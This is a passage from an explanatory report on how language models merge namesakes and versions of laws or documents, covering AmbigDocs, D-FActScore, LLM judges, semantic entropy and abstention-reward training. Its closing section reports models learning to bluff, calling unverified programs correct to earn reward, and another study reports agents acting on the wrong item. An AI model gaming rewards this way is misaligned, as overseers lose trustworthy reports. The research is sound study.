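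Part of the result comes from the prompt, which asked the models to answer from the passages but did not tell them to cover every person with that name. When the researchers added two examples of complete answers, GPT-4's share of complete answers rose from 38.9% to 58.6%, and its share of merged answers fell from 21.0% to 12.8%. The examples did not reduce Mistral's merged answers, and Llama 2 7B gave fewer complete answers with them.

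All these models are now old. *Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Conflicting Evidence* (2025) reports better results on AmbigDocs with MADAM-RAG, a method that gives each document to a separate copy of the model and has the copies debate. With Llama 3.3 70B, it beat another method for handling conflicting documents by 11.4%. But it reached only 34.4% on RAMDocs, a harder test that mixes documents about namesakes with misinformation and irrelevant text, so the model has to resolve real conflicts without treating differences between namesakes as conflicts.

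Yang and colleagues gave newer models 1,000 AmbigDocs questions and measured how evenly each answer drew on the documents. On a scale where 0 means equal use and 100 means reliance on a single document, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 20.5, Claude 4.5 Sonnet 24.3 and GPT-5 26.1. For the smaller Llama 3.1 8B, the first document contributed 69.0% of the answer on average, although most questions came with two or three. (The bias does not always favour the first document. In the ConflictBank experiments, larger models gave more weight to later evidence.)

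However, this measure does not detect conflation. An answer that gives one Judge Day three birthplaces could get a perfect score if it draws equally on all three documents. The newer results therefore show that models still neglect some namesakes, but not how often current models merge them.

### When a name outweighs the evidence

In *When Names Cross Scripts*, Chen and Zhang (2026) tested whether names help or hurt when a model decides if two records describe the same person. They used people from the Mongol world, whose names appear in several languages and scripts. One person can have very different names in different sources, and two people can share a name, such as the two women called Oghul Qaimish.

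The main test had 108 pairs of records, and in half of the pairs both records were about the same person. The models saw only the names, only descriptions from historical sources, or both. They could answer "same", "different" or "ambiguous", and the scoring counted "ambiguous" as wrong.

| Model | Names only | Descriptions only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 32.41% | 87.04% | 100.00% |
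| GPT-5.6 Luna | 6.48% | 80.56% | 99.07% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 4.63% | 92.59% | 99.07% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 20.37% | 94.44% | 100.00% |
| Qwen3-8B | 75.00% | 94.44% | 87.96% |

Restoring the names helped four of the five models but lowered Qwen3-8B's accuracy from 94.44% to 87.96%. All 13 of its errors with the names restored were false merges, including ten pairs it had classified correctly from the descriptions alone. Chen and Zhang call this effect surface-form interference. Six of the 13 explanations included an unsupported claim that one name was an alias or transliteration of the other. Four others mentioned conflicting details, such as different roles or dates, but the model still answered "same".

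The overall drop may be due to chance. With the names, Qwen3-8B made ten new errors but corrected three old ones, and a difference at least this large would occur about 9% of the time if the names had no effect. The direction of the errors is still informative, because the model judged all 54 same-person pairs correctly and erred only by treating different people as the same person.

The result has limited relevance to near-duplicates, because good descriptions can let even a small model distinguish people with identical names. Given both names and descriptions, Qwen3-8B correctly separated all five pairs of different people with identical names and correctly judged all seven pairs that the researchers had marked as having similar names. Its false merges involved other pairs, where it often seems to have inferred a link between names that look different. Across all five models, none of the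 25 answers for pairs with identical names were correct with names alone, while 24 were correct with descriptions and the other was "ambiguous".

### Documentation that contradicts memory

A document about one version of something can also conflict with a model's memory of another version. *When LLMs Lag Behind* (Ashik, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 270 changes to functions in Python libraries, all made after the 11 tested models' training data ended in 2023. The models had to write a short program that used the changed function correctly.

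When the models had only a brief description of the change, 74.64% of their programs made at least some use of it, and 42.55% of those ran. Adding the official documentation raised these figures to 92.87% and 66.36%. Asking the models to reason step by step and then check their code raised the share that ran by another 11 percentage points.

In one failure, the documentation described a new NumPy function, unique_values, but GPT-4o mini called the older, better-known function unique and used "unique_values" as a variable name.

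Clear reversions of this kind were uncommon once the models had documentation and checked their work. The 11 models wrote 2,970 programs under those conditions, and 195 of these programs ignored the change. By the researchers' count, 32 of the 195 used only the old function and 24 mixed it with the new one, together about 2% of all programs.

Most of the programs that ignored a change involved modified functions, often with just one parameter changed. The published rates imply that models ignored about 12% of modifications, but only about 1% of replacements or completely new functions. Changing one parameter of a function without renaming it is similar to changing one penalty in a law that keeps its name. The comparison is imperfect, because a program that leaves out a new parameter may still be valid code.

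The share of programs that failed to run also overstates the conflict with memory. Under the best conditions, 781 programs used the change but did not run, and almost half of these failed for unrelated reasons, such as syntax errors. Another 26.6% used wrong parameters, but the study does not report how many of these came from the older version. The tested models were small or old, so current models may follow documentation more reliably.

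### Looking for contradictions

Models often seem to do better when their whole task is to compare two items. In *OpenSanctions Pairs*, GPT-5 Nano looked for contradictions between records and reached an F1 of 94.95%. In one of the test's hard cases, two men on a Pakistani government list were both called Khalid Mehmood and lived in the same province. A rule-based program gave the pair a match score of 0.98 out of 1, although their national identity numbers and fathers' names were different.

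That F1 score is less impressive than it sounds, because about 77% of the pairs were true matches and a program that always answers "same" would score 87.0%. A third of the pairs were matches that OpenSanctions had created automatically, which also raised every method's score. The next table shows separate error rates for matching and non-matching pairs, calculated from the published results for the same basic prompt.

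| Method | Different entities wrongly merged | Same entity wrongly split |
|---|---|---|
| Rule-based program | 62% | 0.5% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 49% | 0.5% |
| GPT-5 Nano | 29% | 1% |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | 6% | 1% |
| GPT-4o | 4% | 1% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 3% | 8% |

GPT-5 Nano wrongly merged almost three in ten pairs of different entities, despite its high F1. The prompt's default answer of "same" encouraged these errors. The stronger models made far fewer false merges with that prompt, so they could find most of the contradictions that mattered. The study did not compare this prompt with one based on similarities, so it does not show that looking for contradictions caused the good results.

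Defaulting to "same" is reasonable when checking sanctions lists, where a missed match can let a listed person through. For summaries, the opposite default is often safer. *AutoOntic* (2026), which describes a system for building databases from text, tells its model to keep entities separate when in doubt, because a wrong merge destroys two entities while a missed merge leaves both intact. Its test for merging is whether every statement true of one item is also true of the other. The two versions of the RAISE Act fail this test because their penalties differ.

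Two documents can contradict each other because they describe different things or because one contains a mistake, and the contradiction alone does not show which. Under the OpenSanctions rule, a contradiction means that the records describe different entities. That conclusion would be right for the two RAISE Act articles but wrong for two articles about the same version, one of which contains a mistake. The language models sometimes made this error with the sanctions records, splitting one person into two because of a small data-entry mistake in a date or identification number.

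### Ability and default behaviour

Together, these studies suggest that models can often distinguish similar items but don't do so reliably when writing an answer. The strongest evidence comes from changes to the instructions. Two worked examples made GPT-4 merge fewer namesakes in AmbigDocs, with the same weights and passages. Chen and Zhang's option to answer "ambiguous" also seems to have mattered. When shown only names, the GPT-5.6 models and Gemini chose it for 65% to 95% of the pairs, whereas models in ordinary question answering almost never ask which entity the user means.

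Smaller models may lack some of the ability. In Chen and Zhang's main test, Qwen3-8B never answered "ambiguous" when given only names. It did give that answer for ten other pairs, but there the instructions said that experts had not settled the question. GPT-5 Nano missed many contradictions even though it was instructed to look for them. The tasks are also hard to compare because the sanctions records had separate fields for dates and identification numbers, which makes contradictions easier to find than in two news articles. None of these studies tested whether the same model, given the same documents, merged their subjects more often when answering a question than when asked directly whether the subjects matched.

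Agents that act for a user can also skip the comparison. In *Entity Binding Failures in Tool-Augmented Agents* (2026), models always chose the right tool but sometimes applied it to the wrong item. They emailed the wrong Alex, or deleted one of several old launch plans when the request did not specify which. In the test, rules that took the item's identity into account before the agent could act prevented these errors.

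A summariser could run a similar check before writing about the RAISE Act. It could record the version, date and penalty that each article gives, and combine two articles only if they describe the same version of the act. If an article does not say which version it describes, the summariser could report its figure separately, with the article's date, instead of using it to correct another article.

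## How to measure conflation

A fact-checker who looks up each statement separately may find no errors in a conflated answer. Chiang and Lee demonstrated this in *Merging Facts, Crafting Fallacies* (2024), using 500 names from Wikipedia shared by an average of 4.6 people each. They gave language models Wikipedia passages for each name and asked for a biography. Llama-2-13b-chat wrote that Dick Hanley was born in 1936 and died in 1970, combining a swimmer's year of birth with an American football coach's year of death.

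### True statements about the wrong person

FActScore, a common measure of factual accuracy that Min and colleagues introduced in 2023, gives this biography full marks. It splits a text into atomic facts, which are short sentences with one piece of information each, and looks for support for each fact in a source such as Wikipedia:

FActScore = supported facts / all facts

Wikipedia supports both dates, though in different articles. Checks on citations have the same weakness.

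Chiang and Lee corrected the measure by adding two steps. Their version, D-FActScore, first groups the facts that a reader without other knowledge would take to be about the same person. It then finds the real person who best fits each group, and checks the whole group against that person's article alone:

D-FActScore = facts supported by the article for their group / all facts

Suppose a biography presents Dick Hanley as one man and contains ten facts. Six are true only of the swimmer, three only of the coach, and one of neither. The FActScore is 9/10. D-FActScore puts all ten facts in one group and matches the group to the swimmer, who fits it best, so the score is 6/10. If the text had introduced the coach as another man of the same name, his three facts would have formed their own group and both scores would be 9/10.

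Human annotators scored 100 biographies from each of three models:

| Model | FActScore | D-FActScore | People a reader would distinguish | People the facts came from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) | 98.3% | 92.1% | 2.2 | 2.3 |
| Tulu 2 13B | 91.9% | 83.2% | 1.3 | 1.7 |
| Llama 2 13B | 94.8% | 78.4% | 1.0 | 1.7 |

The correction reverses the order of the last two models. Llama was good at copying sentences from the passages, which FActScore rewards, but it presented almost every set of namesakes as one person. These models date from 2023, so their scores are weak evidence about current models. An automatic version of D-FActScore ranked the models in the same order as the annotators did but was more lenient, giving Llama 86.4%.

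D-FActScore works less well for versions of one law, because most statements about one version are also true of the other. Suppose a summary of the RAISE Act has 20 statements, of which 18 fit both versions, one fits only the bill passed in June 2025 and one fits only the version signed in December. The summary scores 100% on FActScore and still 95% on D-FActScore, although the statement from the wrong version may be the penalty the reader wanted to know. A test for near-duplicates should therefore concentrate on the facts that differ between them. D-FActScore also needs evidence already sorted by person or version. Wikipedia has separate articles for namesakes, but news coverage of a bill is rarely sorted by draft.

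### Writing down everything a model knows

A test can only find errors in answers to questions its designers thought to ask. Two studies from 2026 avoided this limit by having models write out their knowledge at length.

*GPTKB 2.0*, the knowledge base described in *Constructing Disambiguated Knowledge Bases from Large Language Models at Scale*, grew from a single entry for the American engineer Vannevar Bush. GPT-5.1 listed facts about Bush, then about the entities in those facts, and so on, until the knowledge base held 38.4 million facts about 1.6 million entities. For each name, the system retrieved the five most similar entries, and GPT-5 mini decided whether the name referred to one of them. For example, when GPT-5.1 listed "Munich" as a notable work of the actor Mathieu Amalric, the existing entry described the capital of Bavaria, so the system created a second entry for the film.

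The researchers checked 100 cases of each type of decision by hand:

| What they checked | Errors in 100 cases |
|---|---|
| Merges of mentions with the same name | 2 false merges |
| Merges of mentions with different names | 9 false merges |
| Separate entries with the same name | 0 false splits |
| Entries that might have a duplicate under another name | 5 false splits |

Samples of this size leave a wide margin of error. Two errors in 100 are compatible with a true rate from about 0.2% to 7%. The last check covered only duplicates with fairly similar names, so the true rate of false splits may be higher.

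Without this sorting, the errors would have been far more common. About 132,000 of the entities, or one in twelve, share a name with at least one other. *GPTKB 2.0* compares its results with a version that treats each spelling as one entity. In that version the Eurozone has 365 members, compared with 30 in *GPTKB 2.0* and 21 in reality. Duplicate entries for one country can also inflate this count, and the paper does not separate their effect from that of conflation.

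The low error rates measure how well the system sorted names, not how often GPT-5.1 attributes one entity's facts to another. Every prompt the system sent for facts about an entity included a short description, such as "a 2005 historical drama thriller film". Few users describe their subject this carefully, so conflation could be more common in ordinary use.

Saeed and Razniewski (2026), in *LLMpedia*, had three models write about 1.3 million encyclopedia articles from memory. Their system merges entities with identical names, so it can treat the German city of Dresden and an American town called Dresden as one entity. They acknowledge this limitation, but their main results include no rate of false merges or false splits.

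They did check individual claims. In a random sample of articles by GPT-5 mini, for subjects that Wikipedia covers, Wikipedia supported 68.4% of the claims and contradicted 1.2%. It did not settle the remaining 30.5%. The low rate of contradiction does not show that conflation was rare. The checking program searched for evidence by the subject's name, so it could have found a namesake's page and counted a borrowed fact as true. Had it found the right page, that page would often have said nothing about the borrowed fact, which would then count as unverifiable. (Both possibilities are inferences from the method. Saeed and Razniewski attribute the unverifiable claims mainly to gaps in Wikipedia's coverage.)

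### Can another model do the checking?

Many evaluations use a second language model to judge the first one's answers. *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* (Shah, Kakade and Patel, 2026) tests whether these judges notice when an answer cites a document that a newer one has replaced. It uses RFCs, the numbered documents that define technical standards for the internet. The publisher's index records which RFC replaced which, so the correct result is known in every case.

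The researchers took 48 replacements. For each one they wrote an answer that wrongly cited the old document, and three answers that were correct:

- The first cited the new document.
- The second cited the old document, but for a date before the replacement existed.
- The third was a decoy from another pair of RFCs. It cited an older document that a newer one had updated without replacing, so the older one was still in force.

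The judges saw the titles, dates and abstracts of both documents, without any sentence that stated the replacement.

| Judge | Outdated citations caught, of 48 | False alarms on decoys, of 48 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 46 | 8 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 43 | 6 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37 | 9 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 31 | 6 |

Every decoy that a judge flagged had almost the same title as the newer document. The judges seem to have treated close resemblance as a sign of replacement, which is often right for RFCs but a poor rule for near-duplicates in general. Some of these false alarms are debatable because a few of the updates introduced a new protocol version that a reader might reasonably prefer.

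The researchers then added a line from a record of replacements. When the record was correct, each judge caught at least 47 of the 48 outdated citations, and false alarms on decoys fell to zero for three judges and to four for Claude. But a lookup in the same record, with no language model, catches all 48 and raises no false alarms.

Real records have gaps, so Shah and colleagues also deleted half the replacements from the record, which then listed those old documents as still in force. Of the 24 affected citations, Gemini caught 23 with no record and 1 with the incomplete record. GPT-5.5's catches fell from 23 to 9, Claude's from 17 to 9 and Gemma's from 13 to 0. The judges could still read both documents, but they passed most of the missed answers without comment. Warning them that the record might be incomplete restored most of the lost catches for every judge except Gemma, but it also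 brought back roughly the same false alarms on decoys as before.

How a judge is scored also affects the results. Gemini objected to 22 of the 48 answers that cited the current document, but none of these objections was that the document was outdated. Counting every objection would have produced 22 false alarms about outdated documents instead of none. In an earlier trial, the smaller model Qwen 2.5 32B caught 42 of 48 outdated citations, about as many as the best judges. But it also objected to 43 of the 48 answers that cited the same documents for a date when they were still in force. Its catch rate alone would not have shown that it was rejecting old documents without comparing dates.

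These results support using questions with short, fixed answers that a program can check, as in FiscalQA Pro. For a question about the maximum first penalty in the signed RAISE Act, a program can mark "$1 million" as right and identify "$10 million" as the June figure, without determining whether two similar texts are the same. The program must accept different ways of writing an amount, and the method cannot cover facts that need a long explanation. Each question should cover only one item, because automatic scoring like that of AmbigDocs cannot detect facts swapped between two items.

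### Errors that the model repeats

Some methods look for errors without a reference answer by asking the model the same question several times. If the answers differ, the model is probably uncertain. A well-known version, semantic entropy, groups the sampled answers by meaning and calculates the entropy of the groups' shares, which is low when most answers agree. *HalluScan* (2026), which compares the method with other hallucination detectors, interprets low entropy as a sign of factual grounding.

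Suppose a model answers the question about the signed RAISE Act ten times. If five answers give $1 million and five give $10 million, the entropy is log 2, or about 0.69, and the method raises a warning. If all ten wrongly give $10 million, the entropy is 0, the same as if all ten were right. The method therefore misses conflation when a model consistently gives the figure from the better-known version.

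Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, tested how well semantic entropy detects errors that a model repeats. They sampled 15 answers to each question in two sets of trivia and science questions, and called an error self-consistent if every sample repeated it. Semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.82 to 0.92 across four models on errors that varied between samples, but only 0.36 to 0.54 on self-consistent errors, which is about chance or worse.

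Part of that gap follows from the definition, since an error that never varies has no entropy to detect. Asking the model whether its answer was true also worked less well on self-consistent errors, as did reading its internal states with a trained classifier. Among Qwen and Llama models with 1 to 72 billion parameters, larger ones made far fewer inconsistent errors, but the rate of self-consistent errors stayed about the same or rose slightly. A larger model's remaining errors are therefore more likely to be ones that repeated sampling cannot catch.

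*The Confidence Manifold* (2026) found a similar weakness on TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions. Wrong answers were only slightly more varied than right ones, and semantic entropy separated them with an AUROC of 0.58. Neither study isolated conflation, but the results are relevant because a strong association in the training text can produce the same wrong answer each time, whether that answer is a popular myth or the better-known of two laws.

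A second model can help catch errors that the first makes consistently. Tan and colleagues found that Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5-14B made a self-consistent error. But agreement between models may be less reassuring for near-duplicates, because different models learn from much the same text and can absorb the same imbalance. For instance, the ten models in *Correct Code, Vulnerable Dependencies* mostly chose the same version of the Requests library when nobody specified one.

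Rewording a question reveals some errors that repeating it does not. In *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026) asked two small models each question in up to 30 equivalent wordings, with different instructions and sampling settings. When the instructions did not mention uncertainty, at least one variation produced the right answer for 62% of the questions a model first got wrong. For another 36%, every variation produced a wrong answer with no sign of doubt.

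When the researchers added an instruction that allowed "I don't know", most of the persistent errors became expressions of uncertainty, and only 4% of the wrong answers remained both persistent and confident. Those were the hardest to detect, and seven uncertainty-based detectors missed an average of 50.4% of them. About ten wordings were enough to classify most questions the same way as all 30.

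### What general benchmarks record

Larger tests of factual knowledge cover many more subjects but do not isolate conflation. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, describe a benchmark by the company Artificial Analysis with 6,000 questions on 42 topics, including law and programming languages. Models answer from memory, with instructions to answer only if they are confident. A grading model marks each answer as correct (c), partially correct (p), incorrect (i) or not attempted (a). The two main measures are

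index = 100 × (c − i) / (c + p + i + a)

hallucination rate = i / (p + i + a)

If a model gets 60 of 100 questions right, 5 partially right and 15 wrong, and leaves 20 unanswered, its index is 45. Its hallucination rate is 15/40, or 37.5%, because the rate covers only the questions the model did not get fully right.

In the first version of the benchmark, only three of 36 models had an index above zero, and the best reached 4.8. Scores have since risen steeply. In autumn 2026, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* listed Gemini 4 Carbon first with an index of 54, although this version excluded questions that had become too easy. Claude Fable 5.1 was the most accurate model, at 68%, and Gemini 4 Argon had the lowest hallucination rate, at 4%.

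These figures show that some models now rarely guess when they lack an answer, but not how often a wrong answer came from a near-duplicate. In the example above, the index would be the same whether all 15 wrong answers were facts about a similar item or none were.

The benchmark also removes ambiguity on purpose. For example, "Which case addressed remoteness of damage in contract law?" became a question about a Privy Council case decided in 2020, and questions include software version numbers when the answer depends on them. This makes the grading fairer, but it gives the model details that users often leave out. Requests for more context and refusals both count as "not attempted", so the benchmark does not measure whether a model asks for context when it should.

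*KGHaluBench* (2026), which tests knowledge about entities, shows why abstentions need their own category. Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B each gave answers matching the entity's description for 38.8% of the questions, but Llama's hallucination rate was 30.0% and Gemma's was 58.7% because Llama abstained more often. Frequent abstention also makes a model less useful, and GPT-5 mini declined to answer about half the questions.

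### A paired test

A test of conflation can combine these methods by asking a model the same question about both members of a pair. The design below draws on the studies above, but it is not a published benchmark and its counts are invented.

The first step is to choose pairs of near-duplicates and, for each pair, a fact that differs between them and that an official source records. The tester then asks about each item in a fresh conversation, so that one question cannot influence the other. For the question "What is the maximum penalty for a first violation in the RAISE Act as signed in December 2025?", a program would sort the answers as follows:

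| Class | Example |
|---|---|
| Right | $1 million |
| The other item's answer | $10 million |
| Other error | $5 million |
| Abstention or clarifying question | "I'm not sure what the signed version says" |

Testers should decide before scoring how to count answers that give both figures. An answer that assigns each figure to its version is correct. One that doesn't say which is which treats the versions as one, so it should be counted with the answers that give the other item's figure. Testers should also check abstentions for specific claims. In *PhantomBench* (2026), which asks models about things that do not exist, 35.9% of the 64 abstentions examined by hand still contained specific claims about related subjects. If a model says that it is unsure and then offers $10 million as the likely figure, the tester should count a conflation, but not a confident one.

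Two rates summarise the results:

conflation rate = other item's answers / all questions

confident-conflation rate = other item's answers given without any sign of doubt / all questions

Suppose a tester asks about both items in 200 pairs.

| Item asked about | Right | Other item's answer | Of these, without doubt | Other error | Abstention or clarifying question |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Better-known | 170 | 6 | 5 | 14 | 10 |
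| Lesser-known | 90 | 48 | 36 | 22 | 40 |

For the better-known items, the conflation rate is 3% (6/200) and the confident-conflation rate is 2.5% (5/200). For the lesser-known items, the rates are 24% (48/200) and 18% (36/200). Averaging the two groups would give a conflation rate of 13.5% and hide the difference between them. An ordinary benchmark would record 70 wrong answers about the lesser-known items without showing that 48 of them came from conflation with similarly named items.

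The tester should report the share of right answers next to these rates, since a model could reach a conflation rate of zero by never answering. Repeating each question in about ten wordings, as Kim and colleagues recommend for their own labels, would separate occasional slips from conflations that the model makes every time. The ten wordings should still count as one item, because counting them as ten would make the results look more certain than they are. Shah and colleagues likewise treated each pair of documents, not each reply, as the unit of analysis.

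### Controls

A wrong answer can match the other item's fact by accident. Any error on a yes-or-no question gives the opposite answer, and penalties can also match by chance because laws tend to use round figures. A control group with unambiguous names helps to estimate how often this happens. The tester pairs each lesser-known item with an equally obscure one of the same kind that has no near-duplicate, asks the model for the same type of fact about this control item, and counts how often it gives the better-known item's answer. If that happens in 8 of 200 cases, or 4%, then about 20 of the 24 percentage points are likely to come from the similarity between the items.

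Tests also need to control for popularity, because a model may never have learned the rarer fact. The tester can compare pairs in which one item is much better known with pairs whose items are about equally well known. If popularity drives the errors, the model should mostly substitute the better-known item in the first group and err about equally in both directions in the second. Popularity may matter less when a model has documents to read. When Chiang and Lee supplied passages covering several namesakes and a model wrote about just one, it chose the one with the most-viewed Wikipedia page in only 45% to 55% of cases.

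The tester can check whether the model has learned the rarer fact by showing it both values and asking which belongs to which item. If the model usually matches them correctly but gives the wrong value when asked without seeing the two values, it has learned the fact but fails to recall it. Guessing would be right half the time, so this check is meaningful only over many pairs.

The tester should also vary how much distinguishing detail each question includes. For example, the tester could ask about an executive order by its number alone, then add the date, then the president, and see whether the conflation rate falls. Questions that leave out every distinguishing detail, such as "What is the maximum penalty under the RAISE Act?", belong in a separate table, because they have no single right answer.

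Running the same pairs from memory, with a search tool and with the right documents supplied would also show where the error arises.

There are too few executive orders on AI to measure a reliable conflation rate. The four AI orders, 14110, 14141, 14179 and 14365, form only six pairs. A measured rate of 24% has a margin of error of about plus or minus 19 percentage points with 20 pairs, and about 6 points even with 200. A tester would have to include orders on many other subjects, and could then only infer the rate for AI orders. Signing dates are simple to compare because every order has one. Order 14179 has no counterpart to the reporting requirement in Order 14110, but asking what it requires companies to report is still useful if "nothing" counts as the right answer.

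## Training models to ask, qualify or abstain

A model that is about to conflate two executive orders could instead express uncertainty, ask which order the user means, or say which one it is describing. Whether it learns to do this depends partly on how developers score its answers.

### The incentive to guess

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), Kalai, Nachum and colleagues argue that a model's original training makes some errors hard to avoid. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, they expect the model to get at least 20% of birthday questions wrong. Later training could teach the model to answer such questions with "I don't know", but the usual scoring discourages this.

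Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer, an abstention or a request for clarification. A guess with even a 1% chance of being right therefore scores better on average than abstaining. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues examined gave no credit for "I don't know". Developers who tune their models to do well on these tests are in effect training them to guess.

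The remedy they propose is to subtract λ points for a wrong answer. The expected score for answering is then

expected score = p − (1 − p)λ

Answering is worthwhile when this is above zero. To put the break-even point at a chosen confidence t, set p = t and the score to zero, which gives t = (1 − t)λ, and so

λ = t / (1 − t)

The penalty for a wrong answer is 1 point at a confidence threshold of 50%, 3 at 75% and 9 at 90%. (The paper prints 2 for 75%, apparently by mistake.) Kalai and colleagues want mainstream tests to state the threshold in their instructions, so that a model can adjust how readily it answers.

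Suppose a user asks about "Trump's AI order" and the model assigns a 60% probability that the user means Order 14179 and not 14365. The table compares its expected score with that of a model that assigns a 95% probability.

| Threshold | Penalty for a wrong answer | Expected score if 60% sure | Expected score if 95% sure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 0.60 | 0.95 |
| 50% | 1 | 0.20 | 0.90 |
| 75% | 3 | −0.60 | 0.80 |
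| 90% | 9 | −3.00 | 0.50 |

With a penalty of 3 or more, the model that is 60% sure does better by abstaining. But suppose a model is 95% sure that the reporting requirement in Order 14110 belongs to Order 14179. Even with a penalty of 9, its expected score for answering is half a point, so it answers and loses nine points. Only a penalty above 19 would make it abstain, and that would also make it withhold correct answers in which it is equally confident.

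The main difficulty in using such penalties against conflation is that they encourage a model to act on its uncertainty, but a model that has mistaken one order's contents for another's may not be uncertain.

Ambiguity causes a separate scoring problem. Kalai and colleagues give the example of a user who asks about phones, meaning landlines, and gets an answer about cellphones. Their definition of an error excludes such cases because the question and answer alone do not show that anything went wrong. Someone grading an answer to the question about "Trump's AI order" would likewise need to know which order the user meant.

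### Three-way rewards

Developers can apply the same scoring in reinforcement learning, where a model writes several answers, a program scores them, and training makes the higher-scoring ones more likely. Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *TruthRL*, used a reward of 1 for a right answer, 0 for an abstention and −1 for a wrong answer. They trained with Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which compares each answer with the model's other answers to the same question:

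advantage = (reward − group average) / group standard deviation

A three-way reward gives 1 for a right answer, 0 for an abstention and −1 for a wrong answer. An answer's advantage is its reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. If six of eight answers are wrong and two are "I don't know", the average reward is −0.75. Each abstention has an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong answer −0.58, so the model learns to abstain. Under a two-way reward, which gives −1 to everything except a right answer, all eight would get the same reward and the model would learn nothing from them. If instead five answers are right, two are wrong and one is an abstention, the average three-way reward is 0.375. The abstention's reward of 0 is below that average, so training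 makes abstaining less likely.

The table gives average results on four question sets for Llama 3.1 8B with search results in its prompt.

| Training | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| None, only an instruction to abstain when unsure | 37.7% | 54.1% | 8.2% |
| Fine-tuning on correct answers | 41.1% | 58.9% | 0% |
| Two-way reward | 52.2% | 47.7% | 0.1% |
| Three-way reward | 44.4% | 18.8% | 36.8% |

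The three-way reward removed about two thirds of the untrained model's wrong answers. The two-way reward produced more right answers, but the model almost never abstained.

In *Rewarding Intellectual Humility*, Jha, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) kept the rewards of 1 for a correct answer and −1 for a wrong one, but varied the reward r for "I don't know". Answering then has a higher expected reward than abstaining only when the model's confidence is above (1 + r)/2. They trained two small models on medical questions with four options plus "I don't know".

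| Reward for "I don't know" | Break-even confidence | Granite 2B: right / wrong / abstained | Qwen 4B: right / wrong / abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 25% | 49.1% / 50.8% / 0% | 60.6% / 39.3% / 0% |
| −0.25 | 37.5% | 46.4% / 46.4% / 7.0% | 60.0% / 33.3% / 6.5% |
| 0 | 50% | 15.0% / 6.0% / 78.0% | 55.7% / 27.0% / 16.0% |
| 0.3 | 65% | 0% / 0% / 100% | 48.0% / 10.3% / 41.0% |

At −0.5, neither model abstained. The break-even point there is 25%, the accuracy of blind guessing among four options. At 0.3, Qwen's shares of wrong and right answers were each 17 percentage points lower than before training. The test set had only about 100 questions, so differences of a few points may be due to chance.

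### Collapse into constant abstention

Granite's 100% abstention is an example of a failure that *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* (Che, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) analyses. The researchers trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters on a mixture of easy and hard trivia questions. Within ten training steps, its median probability of answering easy questions fell from 100% to below 1%. When forced to answer, the model was still right 94% to 97% of the time.

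The model collapses into abstaining on every question only if answering them all would lose points on average. In that case, training on the hard questions pushes the model towards abstaining, and because the same weights control the decision for every question, it starts to abstain on the easy ones too. When the researchers removed the reward signal from the hard questions, the model kept answering.

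Once the model has stopped answering, it is unlikely to recover. If a is its probability of answering, the reward's effect on the model is proportional to a(1 − a), which is 0.25 when a is 50% but only about 0.001 when a is 0.1%. Developers usually add a term that keeps a model near its original behaviour, much as self-distillation does, but its effect shrinks by the same factor. In one run, a 7-billion-parameter model did recover after about 6,000 steps.

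This condition fits the results for the two medical models, although Jha and colleagues did not test it. Granite answered 46.8% of questions correctly before training. It mostly or entirely stopped answering when trained with break-even points of 50% and 65%, which are both above that accuracy. Qwen answered 67.5% correctly, which is above every break-even point in the table. Training a model mainly on near-duplicates that it gets wrong could therefore risk making it stop answering. Mixing in enough questions that it answers correctly should help.

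GRPO can also change the intended threshold. Suppose a right answer scores 1, an abstention 0 and a wrong answer −9, and a group contains seven abstentions and one answer. GRPO divides by the group's standard deviation, so the answer's advantage is 2.65 if it is right and −2.65 if it is wrong. For a model that rarely answers, the penalty is in effect 1, so training favours answering whenever the model is more than 50% likely to be right, instead of the intended 90%.

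Che and colleagues avoid the collapse by making the model answer every time and report its confidence c. The reward is

2 × correct + 1 − (correct − c)²

where "correct" is 1 or 0. The squared term, known as the Brier score, is smallest on average when c equals the true probability of being right. Only after training does a program withhold answers below a chosen confidence. In three runs, this raised the share of questions answered from 47% to about 80% and accuracy from 43% to 69%. The confidence came from a small added component that read the model's internal state, so the result does not show that a model can state its confidence reliably in words.

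Arora, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully*, kept abstention as something the model chooses but changed what training maximises:

(1 − c) log P(right) + c log(1 − P(wrong))

Here c is the value placed on abstaining, between 0 and 1. As the probability of a right answer approaches zero, its logarithm falls without limit, so training keeps pushing the model to attempt an answer. A sentence in the prompt set the level of caution, from "always attempt an answer" to "avoid guessing". On competition mathematics, the most cautious setting cut a 4-billion-parameter model's errors from 79.1% to 8.9% while lowering its share of right answers by only about 3 percentage points.

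Their method also outperformed confidence reports with a cutoff in these mathematics tests. But the confidence-report version gave correctness a weight of 1, and the weight should be above 1 according to Che and colleagues' analysis, so the comparison does not show which repair is better.

### Rewards that teach bluffing

A reward can also favour a claim that nobody can check. Bottman and Oblomkov (2026), in *Honesty Is a Race*, trained models to judge whether a program was correct. A model could support the verdict "buggy" with an input that made the program fail, and a checker could confirm the failure. No set of tests can prove a program correct, so models received b points for answering "correct" without verification, and r points for a confirmed bug.

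Suppose a model earns a reward of r for a valid failing input, which it finds with probability p, and a reward of b whenever it calls a program correct. On a buggy program, an honest attempt earns pr on average, so bluffing by calling the program correct earns more when b is greater than pr. In seven experimental settings, including logic problems and code, no run that started with pr above b ended in constant bluffing, while runs that started with pr well below b usually did. Rewarding bug-finding too heavily also caused errors. When pr was three times b, both code models called about half of the correct programs buggy.

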